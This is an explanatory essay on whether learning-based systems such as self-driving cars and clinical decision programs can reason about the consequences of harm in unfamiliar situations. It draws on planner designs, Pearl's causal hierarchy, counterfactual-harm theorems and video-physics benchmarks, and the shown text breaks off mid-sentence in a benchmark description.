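# Whether learning-based systems can reason about the consequences of harm in novel situations

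## What it means for a machine to reason about harm

A learning-based system is a machine whose designers fit its perception or choice of action to recorded data instead of writing rules for it. Examples include self-driving cars, many household robots, hospital programs that estimate a patient's risk, and some weapons, though nearly all of them combine fitted parts with written rules. Such systems often avoid hurting people in situations their data cover well, but have more difficulty in situations the data left out. Mistakes can be fatal. In 2018 an automated test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Companies now run driverless cars on public streets, and the same concern applies to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

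Can learning-based systems anticipate who would be hurt, and how badly, in situations new to them? Answering this with evidence requires a modest definition of "reason". A machine reasons about consequences when it chooses an action by working out what the action would cause, so that its choice would change if the outcome did. It might do this with a program written by people, a program fitted to data, or both.

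### Fitting a model to data

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024), a paper on planning for automated vehicles, gives a compact version. For each recorded scene a program generates a finite set of candidate paths, and a neural network turns the scene into a probability for each of them. The candidate closest to the path that the expert driver took counts as the right answer, τ. The error, or loss, is then

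loss = −log P(τ).

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gave the expert's path a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave that path a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss over many scenes. The network will probably learn to brake for pedestrians, because the experts did. But the formula doesn't refer to pedestrians or injury, and it would work equally well for training a network to copy a reckless driver.

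*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that nobody can write a complete specification of a city street, because too many kinds of people and vehicles use it and they keep changing. Engineers therefore accept models fitted to data, which seem to fill the gap. However, these models return graded answers that can change sharply between similar inputs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a network gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, although a person could not tell the frames apart. The designer no longer has to specify the behaviour in advance, but has to show afterwards that the model behaves as intended.

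### What counts as novel

Whether a situation is novel depends on the data a system was trained on. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it. They point out that an older catalogue lists traffic jams as an anomaly, though some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams.

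For the study of harm, a novel situation is one that differs from the training data in a way that changes which action is right. Improbability alone is not enough. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) consider a program that models missiles as having a range of up to 50 km and then encounters one that flies 51 km. The situation is technically new, but the extra kilometre probably makes no difference.

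A situation can be novel because it contains an object, such as an animal, that appears in no training image. It can also be novel because it combines familiar things in an unusual way. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the examples of a tree in the middle of the street and a demonstration, which is an unusual number of ordinary people. Or a rule or a cause can change while everything looks the same. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) studies objects whose mass, friction or elasticity the experimenters have changed without changing how they look, and compares them to a new tennis ball that bounces higher than any ball before it.

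Hidden changes of cause are the nastiest. Chadwick and colleagues describe a simulated fighter jet, under the control of an AI agent, whose task is to destroy an ammunition store while evading missile launchers of a fixed range. Lengthen the range, and the launchers shoot the jet down on its usual route. The agent does not register that anything has changed and sends more aircraft to the same end. (They offer this as an illustrative scenario, without measurements.)

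Two other terms recur in the literature. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which engineers trained a model and those in which people use it, such as driving in a new city. The long tail is the many kinds of events that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week encounters some of these events every week.

### From sensor to steering wheel

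An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and label. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning generates and scores candidate paths for the car, and control turns the best-scoring path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The chain repeats many times a second. Some operators of driverless cars add remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries from the car but do not steer it.

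Scoring is the step at which harm could enter the calculation, so it deserves a closer look. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, publish the arithmetic of a research planner that combines a rule-based component with a learned one. The rule-based component considers fifteen candidates (five target speeds at three positions across the lane) and assumes that every other road user keeps its present velocity. The learned component proposes a path of its own. A checker rejects any proposal that it expects to end in an at-fault collision within two seconds, and if it rejects both, the car brakes hard. What survives receives a score:

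S_total = S_coll · S_driv · S_dir · G_prog · S_perf

S_driv is the share of the path inside the drivable area, S_dir falls when the car drives against traffic, and G_prog falls when it hardly moves. S_perf is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). Because the terms are multiplied together, a zero in any safety term rules the path out.

The collision term S_coll equals one minus the largest share of the car's own footprint that would overlap another object's, so a grazing contact scores near 1. If the car covers roughly ten square metres and a pedestrian a quarter of one, a path straight over the pedestrian loses 2.5% of the collision score, while a path that overlaps half the car with another vehicle loses 50%. The two-second check would normally reject such paths before scoring, and Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept their checker simple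 for a benchmark study, so this example doesn't establish how cars in service behave. Still, a planner can evidently include a collision term without a term for who gets hurt. The rule-based planner in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) also lacks such a term. Among the paths whose estimated probability of collision is below a threshold, it picks the one that covers the most distance, regardless of what the car might hit.

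*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a system drives in separate steps, errors in perception carry into later steps and grow. This problem motivated end-to-end models, in which one network maps sensor data directly to a path or to the controls. A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes further by taking both images and text as input and outputting movements for a robot or car. Hu and colleagues write this as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is a large model trained on images and language, and H turns F's internal state into an action, a. Other designs keep two systems, a slow language model for judgement and a fast planner for motion. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 2-billion-parameter part that generates the path. It prints a reason beside each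 path, but that reason may not be what produced the path.

Labels such as "end-to-end" overstate the contrast between companies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports a remark by Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that the term describes how a system is trained, not how it is laid out. Waymo trains its network end to end but divides it into modules. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast encoder fuses the sensor data, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder predicts what others will do and generates paths. A separate layer then validates the paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as a backstop that tests every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic law.

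### Copying, obeying and predicting

A machine of any design can avoid harm by copying careful drivers, by following fixed rules or avoiding fixed penalties, or by predicting and comparing the outcomes of its options.

Copying is the procedure with the loss function above. In its pure form, it ignores traffic law. *RuleFuser* (2024) describes its imitation planner as "blind" to the traffic rules and contrasts it with a planner that follows user-defined rules and uses no data. Penalties are a softer kind of rule. *QuAD* (2024) has a typical list, with hand-tuned penalties for colliding, following too closely, jerky motion, slow progress, speeding and straying from the lane. Predicting outcomes requires a world model, an internal model that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. The planner runs it once for each option and picks the option with the best predicted result.

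Real systems combine these approaches. In *QuAD*, the fitted planners copy an expert that is itself a program with hand-tuned penalties. Le Large and colleagues found that a rule-based planner and a learned planner each had 25 at-fault collisions in simulation, and that combining them with a shared checker cut the number to 16. Waymo trains its driver on recorded driving and also by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what follows. In reinforcement learning, consequences shape the network during training, but on the road it may still produce a stored response without predicting what that response will cause.

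On an ordinary street, all these methods produce the same behaviour. When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, careful drivers brake, the rule requires yielding, and the forecast shows a collision. The methods agree because drivers and lawmakers had already thought about the consequences, and their habits and rules reflect what they concluded. Schmidt and colleagues quote one such conclusion: drive slowly near parked cars, because children can appear. These habits and rules work as long as situations that look alike continue to have similar consequences.

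Imitation, penalties and prediction can lead a car to act differently in an example from Waymo, where a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it are clear. The recordings used for imitation may contain nothing closer than a stationary car, which drivers pass. Passing the fire would also incur no penalty for a collision or lane departure. A system that predicts consequences would turn the car around if its world model included what fire does to people, but that is a big assumption. Waymo relies on its vision-language model to send a signal that prompts a detour. The signal might come from a forecast of burns and smoke or from a learned association between fire and keeping away, and the detour in this one scene would look the same either way.

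Prediction can also fail outright. When a ball rolls into the road, Yu and colleagues want the car to infer that an unseen child may follow and to slow down. A planner that forecasts only the visible objects, each at its present velocity, compares its options scrupulously in a future that contains no child. NVIDIA's earlier paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) makes the matching complaint about copying: performance stays brittle in rare, dangerous scenes, where examples are few and causal understanding is limited. (The paper is also selling the remedy.)

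### Three levels of causal question

"Causal understanding" has a fairly exact meaning. Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease, and are written P(y | x). Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will stop a headache, and are written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. These are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

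An invented driving example shows why the difference between association and effect matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded moments of driving are emergencies. In the emergencies, 90 drivers brake hard and 9 of them crash, while 8 of the 10 who do not brake hard crash. In the 9,900 calm moments, 99 drivers brake hard and nobody crashes. By association, hard braking looks dangerous, with 9 crashes in 189 cases (4.8%) against 8 in 9,811 (0.08%) without it. To estimate the effect of hard braking, the analyst takes the crash rates with and without it in each kind of moment, and weights them by how common that kind of moment is. The crash risk is then 0.01 × 10% = 0.1% with hard braking and 0.01 × 80% = 0.8% without it, so hard braking cuts the risk to an eighth. The analyst could not have learned this from the data alone, without knowing that emergencies cause both the braking and the crashes.

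In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels. Pearl concludes that systems working by association alone cannot reason about novel actions. This applies to a network fitted only to recordings of other people's driving, but not to every learning-based system, because partial knowledge of the causes can make higher-level questions answerable from lower-level data, as it did in the example. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, since a program that acts and observes the results learns what its actions do. When it practises in a simulator, however, it learns only what they do in the simulator. Counterfactual harm, which is how much worse off a person is than they would have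 been under a stated default action, belongs to the highest level.

### A box or a child

A car approaches an unfamiliar object lying in its lane. It is probably an empty cardboard box and possibly a crouching child. All the numbers that follow are invented. The probability of a child is 5%. If the car drives on, it strikes a child with probability 0.9, at a harm of 1,000 units. If it brakes, it still strikes the child with probability 0.1, but more slowly, at 300 units. Braking also carries a 2% risk that the car behind runs into it, at 20 units. Hitting an empty box costs nothing. The expected harm of each action is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability:

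- Driving on: 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45
- Braking: 0.05 × 0.1 × 300 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9

Braking is the better choice by a wide margin. It remains better at any probability of a child above roughly 1 in 2,200, so a car should not drive on just because the object is probably a box. Below that probability, braking does more harm than good, so braking for every piece of litter is also a mistake.

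The calculation can go wrong in three places, and the table changes one of them at a time.

| What the software gets wrong | Driving on | Braking | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 1.9 | Brake |
| Probability: it puts the chance of a child at 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.40 | Drive on |
| Outcome: it expects a child to move clear, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a strike if it drives on and none if it brakes | 0.05 | 0.40 | Drive on |
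| Weight: it counts injury to a child at 1/200 of its proper value | 0.23 | 0.41 | Drive on |

All three mistakes produce the same collision, and each occurs in the designs above. A system gets the probability wrong when its pedestrian score drops sharply from one frame to the next. A constant-velocity forecast gets the outcome wrong when a person stops or turns. A collision term that measures overlapping footprints gets the weight wrong. Each mistake needs a different repair. Better perception, for example, would not fix a planner that weighs harm to a child by how much ground the child covers.

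### A test of behaviour

A single collision or success can have several causes, so evidence about consequence reasoning has to come from comparisons. For cars, robots, risk models and weapons alike, the test is whether behaviour changes correctly when the consequences change but the appearance hardly does. For example, a self-driving car could be shown a cardboard box, then the same box with a child's shoe sticking out from under a flap. Only a few pixels differ, but the right action has changed. The car's behaviour should also stay the same if the box is painted red, which changes many pixels but not the consequences.

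A fair test has to leave some clue, whether in the scene, in what happened just before, or in common knowledge. The bouncier tennis ball gives no clue until it bounces, so a machine can't be faulted for misjudging the first bounce, but it can be faulted for repeating the mistake, as the agent that kept sending jets did. The tester also needs to know what was in the training data, which outsiders seldom know for commercial systems. If the developers had included a thousand examples of half-hidden children, a pass would show good coverage, which is valuable, rather than an ability to reason about novel situations. A closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next, generally reveals more than a replay of recorded traffic, which, as Waymo observes, doesn't respond to what the car does.

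This is a test of function. A machine could pass it by simulating the collision or by using associations fine enough to pick out the shoe. The wider the range of unfamiliar pairs it passes, the less plausible it is that the machine relies only on stored associations. Passing would not show whether the machine understands what a child is, or whether it cares.

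## What can be proved about avoiding harm when conditions change

A theorem can cover every machine of a certain kind, including machines nobody has built yet, whereas the test with the cardboard box and the shoe covers one machine at a time. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions. The theorems on harm and changed conditions come mainly from researchers at Google DeepMind. They concern what a machine would have to aim for and know to keep avoiding harm once the world differs from its training data.

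### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison with a stated default action into a formula. (They describe the underlying idea as the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy.) Let a be the action, x the circumstances beforehand, y the outcome, U the value of that outcome to the person, and ā the default action. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

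where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default could have produced. For each of these, the formula takes the probability that it would have happened, given what did happen, and multiplies it by how much better off the person would have been. Outcomes that would have been no better count as zero. Benefit is the mirror image. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of an action gives its expected harm before anyone acts.

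Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One drug, which we can call the gentle drug, cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other, the risky drug, cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. The default is no treatment, and the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered alone. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | Live with or without the drug | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Die with or without the drug |
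|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle drug | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Risky drug | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

With either drug, 800 patients survive. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the gentle drug and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the risky one. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A machine that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to killing a hundred more people if it also saves a hundred more.

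Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm:

V = U − λh.

The number λ is the machine's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the two drugs score equally, and at any positive value the gentle drug scores higher.

Ordinary risk aversion cannot replace the harm penalty. In another example from the same paper, Alice has a risky investment, and her AI assistant can multiply it by anything up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however much weight it gives to variance, and it cancels the investment once that weight is large enough. Only the assistant that penalises harm makes the trade, and it does so once λ, the weight on harm, exceeds about 12.

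### Two worlds with the same data

To use the formula, a machine needs information about what would have happened to the same patient under the default. A clinical trial can't provide this, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. In the example, a perfect trial would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. Those figures fit both a drug that kills nobody and one that kills 200 in every 1,000 patients. We know which drug is the gentle one only because the example specifies it.

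Suppose engineers build a prescribing program and give it an objective J(a, x, y), which scores each combination of action, circumstances and actual outcome. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective. Other examples are accuracy, reward, cost functions and scores learned from human feedback. The engineers know about the allergy, so they score a death on the risky drug as worse than a death on the gentle one. As a result, the program prescribes the gentle drug.

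Suppose a new ingredient changes the gentle drug so that, in every thousand patients, it kills a hundred who would have lived and saves a hundred more than before. The risky drug is also reformulated and no longer harms anyone who would have recovered without treatment. The survival rates are still 50%, 80% and 80%, so the new data look exactly like the old. However much new data the engineers use to retrain the program, it keeps prescribing the gentle drug, which now kills people. If the engineers had chosen the opposite scores, the program would instead have been wrong before the drugs changed.

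Theorems 3 and 4 in *Counterfactual harm* generalise this example. An action a is strictly harmful if some other action a′ is at least as good on average and does less harm:

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x].

Theorem 3 is about machines that maximise the person's own utility. For any such machine there is a change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a strictly harmful action maximises its objective. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective:

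for every J there is a shift M → M′ such that a strictly harmful policy maximises E[J | a, x] in M′.

M is a causal model of the world before the change, and M′ is one after it. The theorem requires a default action and at least two alternatives, and the best result of one action must be better than the worst result of another. The proof constructs two worlds with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Since J depends only on those statistics, it ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, and the ranking is wrong in one of them. By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that the penalised objective V never favours a strictly harmful action in any world, provided the machine has the right causal model of that world.

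### How much this proves

Theorem 4 establishes that a bad shift exists but doesn't give its probability. The proof uses a pair of worlds in which every action is equally good on average. A real change of conditions would probably make some actions better on average than others, and an ordinary objective might well pick the better action for that reason.

The balance also means that, in the shifted world of the proof, the machine achieves as much expected utility as any alternative would. In the drug example, its choice therefore doesn't increase the number of deaths, but it does change who dies and what kills them. Theorem 4 gives reason for concern to someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, but not to someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

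The theorem also has an exception that its wording obscures. A machine rewarded only for taking the default action always takes it, and under the formula the default action never does harm. So at least one factual objective is never strictly harmful, though it is useless. The proof avoids this case by comparing the alternatives with each other, and the theorem should be read the same way.

Richens and colleagues apply the harm penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a published model of how symptoms respond to the dose. The recommended dose is 19.3 mg a day if harm carries no extra weight, and 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They report that a somewhat lower dose cuts expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. Harm here means having worse symptoms than without the drug, and doesn't include side effects. There was very little of it to begin with: putting their parameters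 into their formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of about 10 points. These results come from a fitted model, and nobody has tested the lower dose on patients for this purpose. The example does show that a small final gain in effectiveness can bring a proportionally large increase in harm, which a planner that uses only average outcomes would not account for.

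The penalty needs a causal model, which data alone don't supply. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound when the true harm is unknown. For a drug that either works or doesn't, the share of patients it kills cannot exceed either the share who would survive untreated or the share who die on the drug. The smaller of these is 20% for both drugs in the example, so the bound doesn't understate the harm, but it is the same for both drugs. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that a harm-averse machine with a wrong model can still do harm.

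Sometimes an extra assumption makes it possible to calculate how often a system causes harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. Such software can raise average accuracy, but it causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets a case wrong. They confirm that data alone cannot reveal how often this happens, so they assume that shortening a list that still contains the right answer never makes an expert go wrong. Under this assumption, the harm rate is the share of cases in which the unaided expert is right and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. Engineers can calculate this share before anyone uses the software. No experiment can check the assumption, because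 it compares two choices by the same expert at the same moment. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about average success rates, but it gives only a range for the harm rate. In data from two studies of human predictions, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

### Who chooses the default

The harm the formula calculates depends heavily on the default action. If a doctor gives a patient nothing and the patient dies, the harm is zero by definition when the default is no treatment, as it would be for a passing stranger. But if the default is the gentle drug, because clinical guidelines require it, the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.3.

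The choice of default matters just as much for a car. Suppose we add up everyone's injuries in the earlier example, where an object in the lane has a 5% chance of being a child. If the default is to brake, driving on has an expected harm of about 43 units. If the default is to continue at the same speed, driving on counts as harmless even if the car hits someone, while braking has an expected harm of about 0.4 units from rear-end collisions. With that second default, a "harm-averse" car would drive on if λ were above roughly 110. A value that high is not unreasonable, since the aripiprazole calculation used values up to 100.

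*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility, d, instead of a default action. The default utility is how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms her if she ends up below d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse. The definition of causation used here allows some other facts to be held fixed as they actually were when working out what the alternative would have led to.

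In their example, a car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. It will crash in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have. The outcome is worth 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If Bob could expect to be unhurt, then d = 1 and his outcome is below d. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary vehicle, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would in fact have caused the crash, which is worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, and if alerting him counts as an option, the harm was strict. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, the swerve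 does Bob no harm if the default is to carry on, and 0.5 units of harm if the default is to alert him.

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The guideline treatment is the natural default, so the measured harm is zero, even though the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues respond that the default is only a baseline for comparison and does not imply moral approval, and that one should compare the drug with no drug to find out what it did.

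They object in turn that the rival definition counts too many cases as harm, because it considers every alternative. Whether patients take the gentle drug or the risky one, 200 in 1,000 die, and 160 of those 200 would have lived on the other drug. If d is the value of survival, each drug therefore harms 160 patients, and the difference that the original example was meant to capture disappears.

Beckers and colleagues give a military example that is harder for Richens and colleagues. A drone must decide which of two neighbouring camps to bomb. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so by a simple comparison with not bombing, the drone did no harm, which is surely wrong. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a version of their formula that ignores an action's effect on what other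 people do. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model determine the verdict by choosing which effects to ignore.

Neither definition is clearly better, but the choice matters because Theorem 4 does not carry over to the rival definition, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Both definitions require knowledge of what would have happened otherwise, and both leave people to choose the default, which a manufacturer cannot get from driving data.

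### What a robust machine must have learned

The theorems about harm concern a machine's objective. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead examines what information a machine needs, whatever its objective. It considers changes in which something outside the system sets or transforms a variable, as when a treatment cures a disease, and random mixtures of these changes. A machine's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy under the same conditions.

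They prove that if a machine's regret is at most δ under all of these changes, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model shows which variables affect which, and how strongly. Each probability in the model is off by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The result holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

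A small invented example shows how decisions can reveal so much. A hospital program labels wards as high or low risk. A false "high" carries a penalty of 1 and a false "low" a penalty of 9, so the best policy is to answer "high" when the chance that a patient deteriorates exceeds 10%. An outsider describes a series of wards to the program, and in each one a larger share of patients, chosen at random, has a certain infection. Patients without the infection never deteriorate. The program switches to "high" when the infected share reaches 25%. If r is the fraction of infected patients who deteriorate because of the infection, then 0.25 × r = 0.10, so the outsider can conclude that r is 40% without having seen a patient. If the outsider instead describes wards where a harmless drug has raised everyone's temperature, and the label stays the same, then fever does not cause deterioration in these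 wards, even if the two usually occur together. The proof of the theorem applies this method systematically, searching for the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

The theorem limits what pure imitation can achieve. If good performance under every such change requires a causal model, a machine cannot achieve it by learning from data that leave the causes undetermined. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on labelled cases. However many cases it sees, it can learn how features and labels are associated, but in general not whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. It needs to know this to cope with changes in either.

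The theorem is also encouraging for learning-based systems because it applies to any architecture and training method. A robust network has therefore learned about causes, not only correlations, even if its designers never wrote a causal model into it. But it is hard to establish that a network is robust in this sense, since no finite set of tests covers every change. A network that does well in ten cities may have learned only patterns specific to those cities.

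The model that their theorem yields provides only part of what formal definitions of harm need, although Richens and Everitt suggest it could support them. The model is interventional, meaning it predicts what each action will do on average, while the harm formula is counterfactual. A machine could have an exact model of how survival depends on the choice of drug and still be unable to identify which drug kills people, because it would also have to represent something more, such as the allergy.

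Their theorem has limits that matter on the road:

- It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment on which their success depends, such as a diagnosis. Braking changes what happens next, so driving is excluded. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
- It treats changes as alterations to variables that already exist. The arrival of an entirely new variable, such as a kind of vehicle that nobody had seen before, does not fit naturally.
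- The machine is told what has changed. For the claim that robustness requires a causal model, this makes no difference, because a machine that copes without being told could also cope with being told. For the claim that a causal model is enough, it makes a great deal of difference. The simulated fighter jet that flew into longer-range missiles could have had a perfect model of missiles and still been shot down, because nobody had told it about the new range.

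### Machines whose actions change the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove the first of these limits. Their agents act step by step in an environment that responds. The agents pursue goals with up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and on every goal their chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. (Here δ is a failure rate.) The theorem is that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with

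|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that can reliably pursue many-step goals must have learned what its actions do. A second theorem shows that this doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. They can act optimally without their policies revealing anything about how likely each outcome of their actions is.

The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. Take n = 51 and δ = 0.2, so that (n − 1)(1 − δ) = 40. If an action has a 50% chance of some result, the estimate is within 11 percentage points of the true value. If it has a 1% chance, the estimate is within 2.2 percentage points, so the agent's policy could still treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note more generally that an agent that is less than perfect, or whose goals are of limited length, need not learn improbable transitions. This is a serious gap for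 reasoning about the consequences of rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which no car does, and that only the goal varies while the environment's rules stay the same. According to the paper, coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The theorem proves that the policy contains the information in the agent's model, in the sense that an algorithm can extract it, but the agent doesn't necessarily consult that model when it acts.

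In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the extraction worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. However, average accuracy in such a small simulated environment does not guarantee accuracy about rare events on a street.

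### Recognising the unfamiliar

Nobody tells a machine on the road that conditions have changed. It might still be safe if it could recognise unfamiliar situations and slow down or ask for help. Some simple arguments show how much this can help.

Some changes cannot be detected by monitoring inputs and outcomes. When the two drugs swapped their effects, the patients looked the same as before and died at the same rates.

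Where there is something to detect, overlap sets a limit. Suppose that familiar scenes produce a sensor reading x with probability p(x), and that unfamiliar scenes produce it with probability q(x). If the detector raises an alarm at x, it adds p(x) to its rate of false alarms. If it stays silent, it adds q(x) to its rate of misses. Whatever it does, it adds at least the smaller of the two, so

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ Σ min{p(x), q(x)}.

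If the overlap on the right is 30%, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 25% of unfamiliar scenes. More training doesn't lower this minimum, but better sensors might, because they can separate scenes that used to look alike.

In practice the designers don't know q, since they have no data on situations they haven't yet met. They can tune a detector to raise no alarm on 99% of familiar scenes, but familiar scenes alone can't rule out novel ones that all fall within the range where it raises no alarm, so the designers have to assume something about what novel scenes look like. They might assume that these look unlike anything in the training data, which is reasonable for an escaped animal but not for a crowd of ordinary people in the middle of the road.

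A series of observations can reveal a change in conditions that a single observation does not. If a disease that causes certain symptoms becomes more common, the symptoms become more common too, and a hospital program could detect the increase before anyone confirms a diagnosis. But a self-driving car approaching a child may not have time to collect several observations.

When dangerously unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, a detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake for about a hundred scenes it could have handled for each dangerous one detected, risking a rear-end collision each time.

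## Tests of predicting outcomes in unfamiliar environments

A self-driving car that recognises an unfamiliar scene and slows down must still predict what will happen next. Researchers can test this ability safely by showing a model short videos or having it play games without being given the rules. So far, video models have predicted everyday physics poorly, while the strongest language model can learn the rules of a simple game in fewer moves than a typical person needs.

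### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events and timing how long they look, since a long look suggests surprise. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machines, using 1,416 realistic clips of about ten seconds each, made with a video-game engine. Half the clips break one of four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumps, and don't pass through each other.

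The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, and in two of the clips a brick obstacle stands in its way. The ball should roll straight on unless the obstacle makes it change course. A model can't succeed by learning that straight paths look normal, because the same motion is possible in one clip and impossible in another. In every scene, something also goes out of view, either because an object hides it or because the camera turns away, so the model has to remember it.

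Bordes and colleagues asked language models that accept video whether the events shown were plausible. For models that predict the next stretch of a video, they measured surprise by the size of the prediction error, which should be larger for an impossible clip than for the matching possible one.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A majority vote of three people was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. The best model, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, and 64.4% on the easiest scenes. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Bordes and colleagues tried most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

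An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on an older, simpler version of the test and 53.8% on the new one. It had apparently learned how objects behave in plain scenes, but this helped little when the backgrounds were busy, the camera moved and objects stayed out of sight for longer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Continuing a video

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test in which a model continues a video of a real experiment. The test has 66 small experiments with solid objects, liquids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed from three angles for eight seconds. The model receives a written description and the frame at the three-second mark (some models receive the first three seconds of video) and generates the remaining five seconds. A program compares the generated video with the real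 one.

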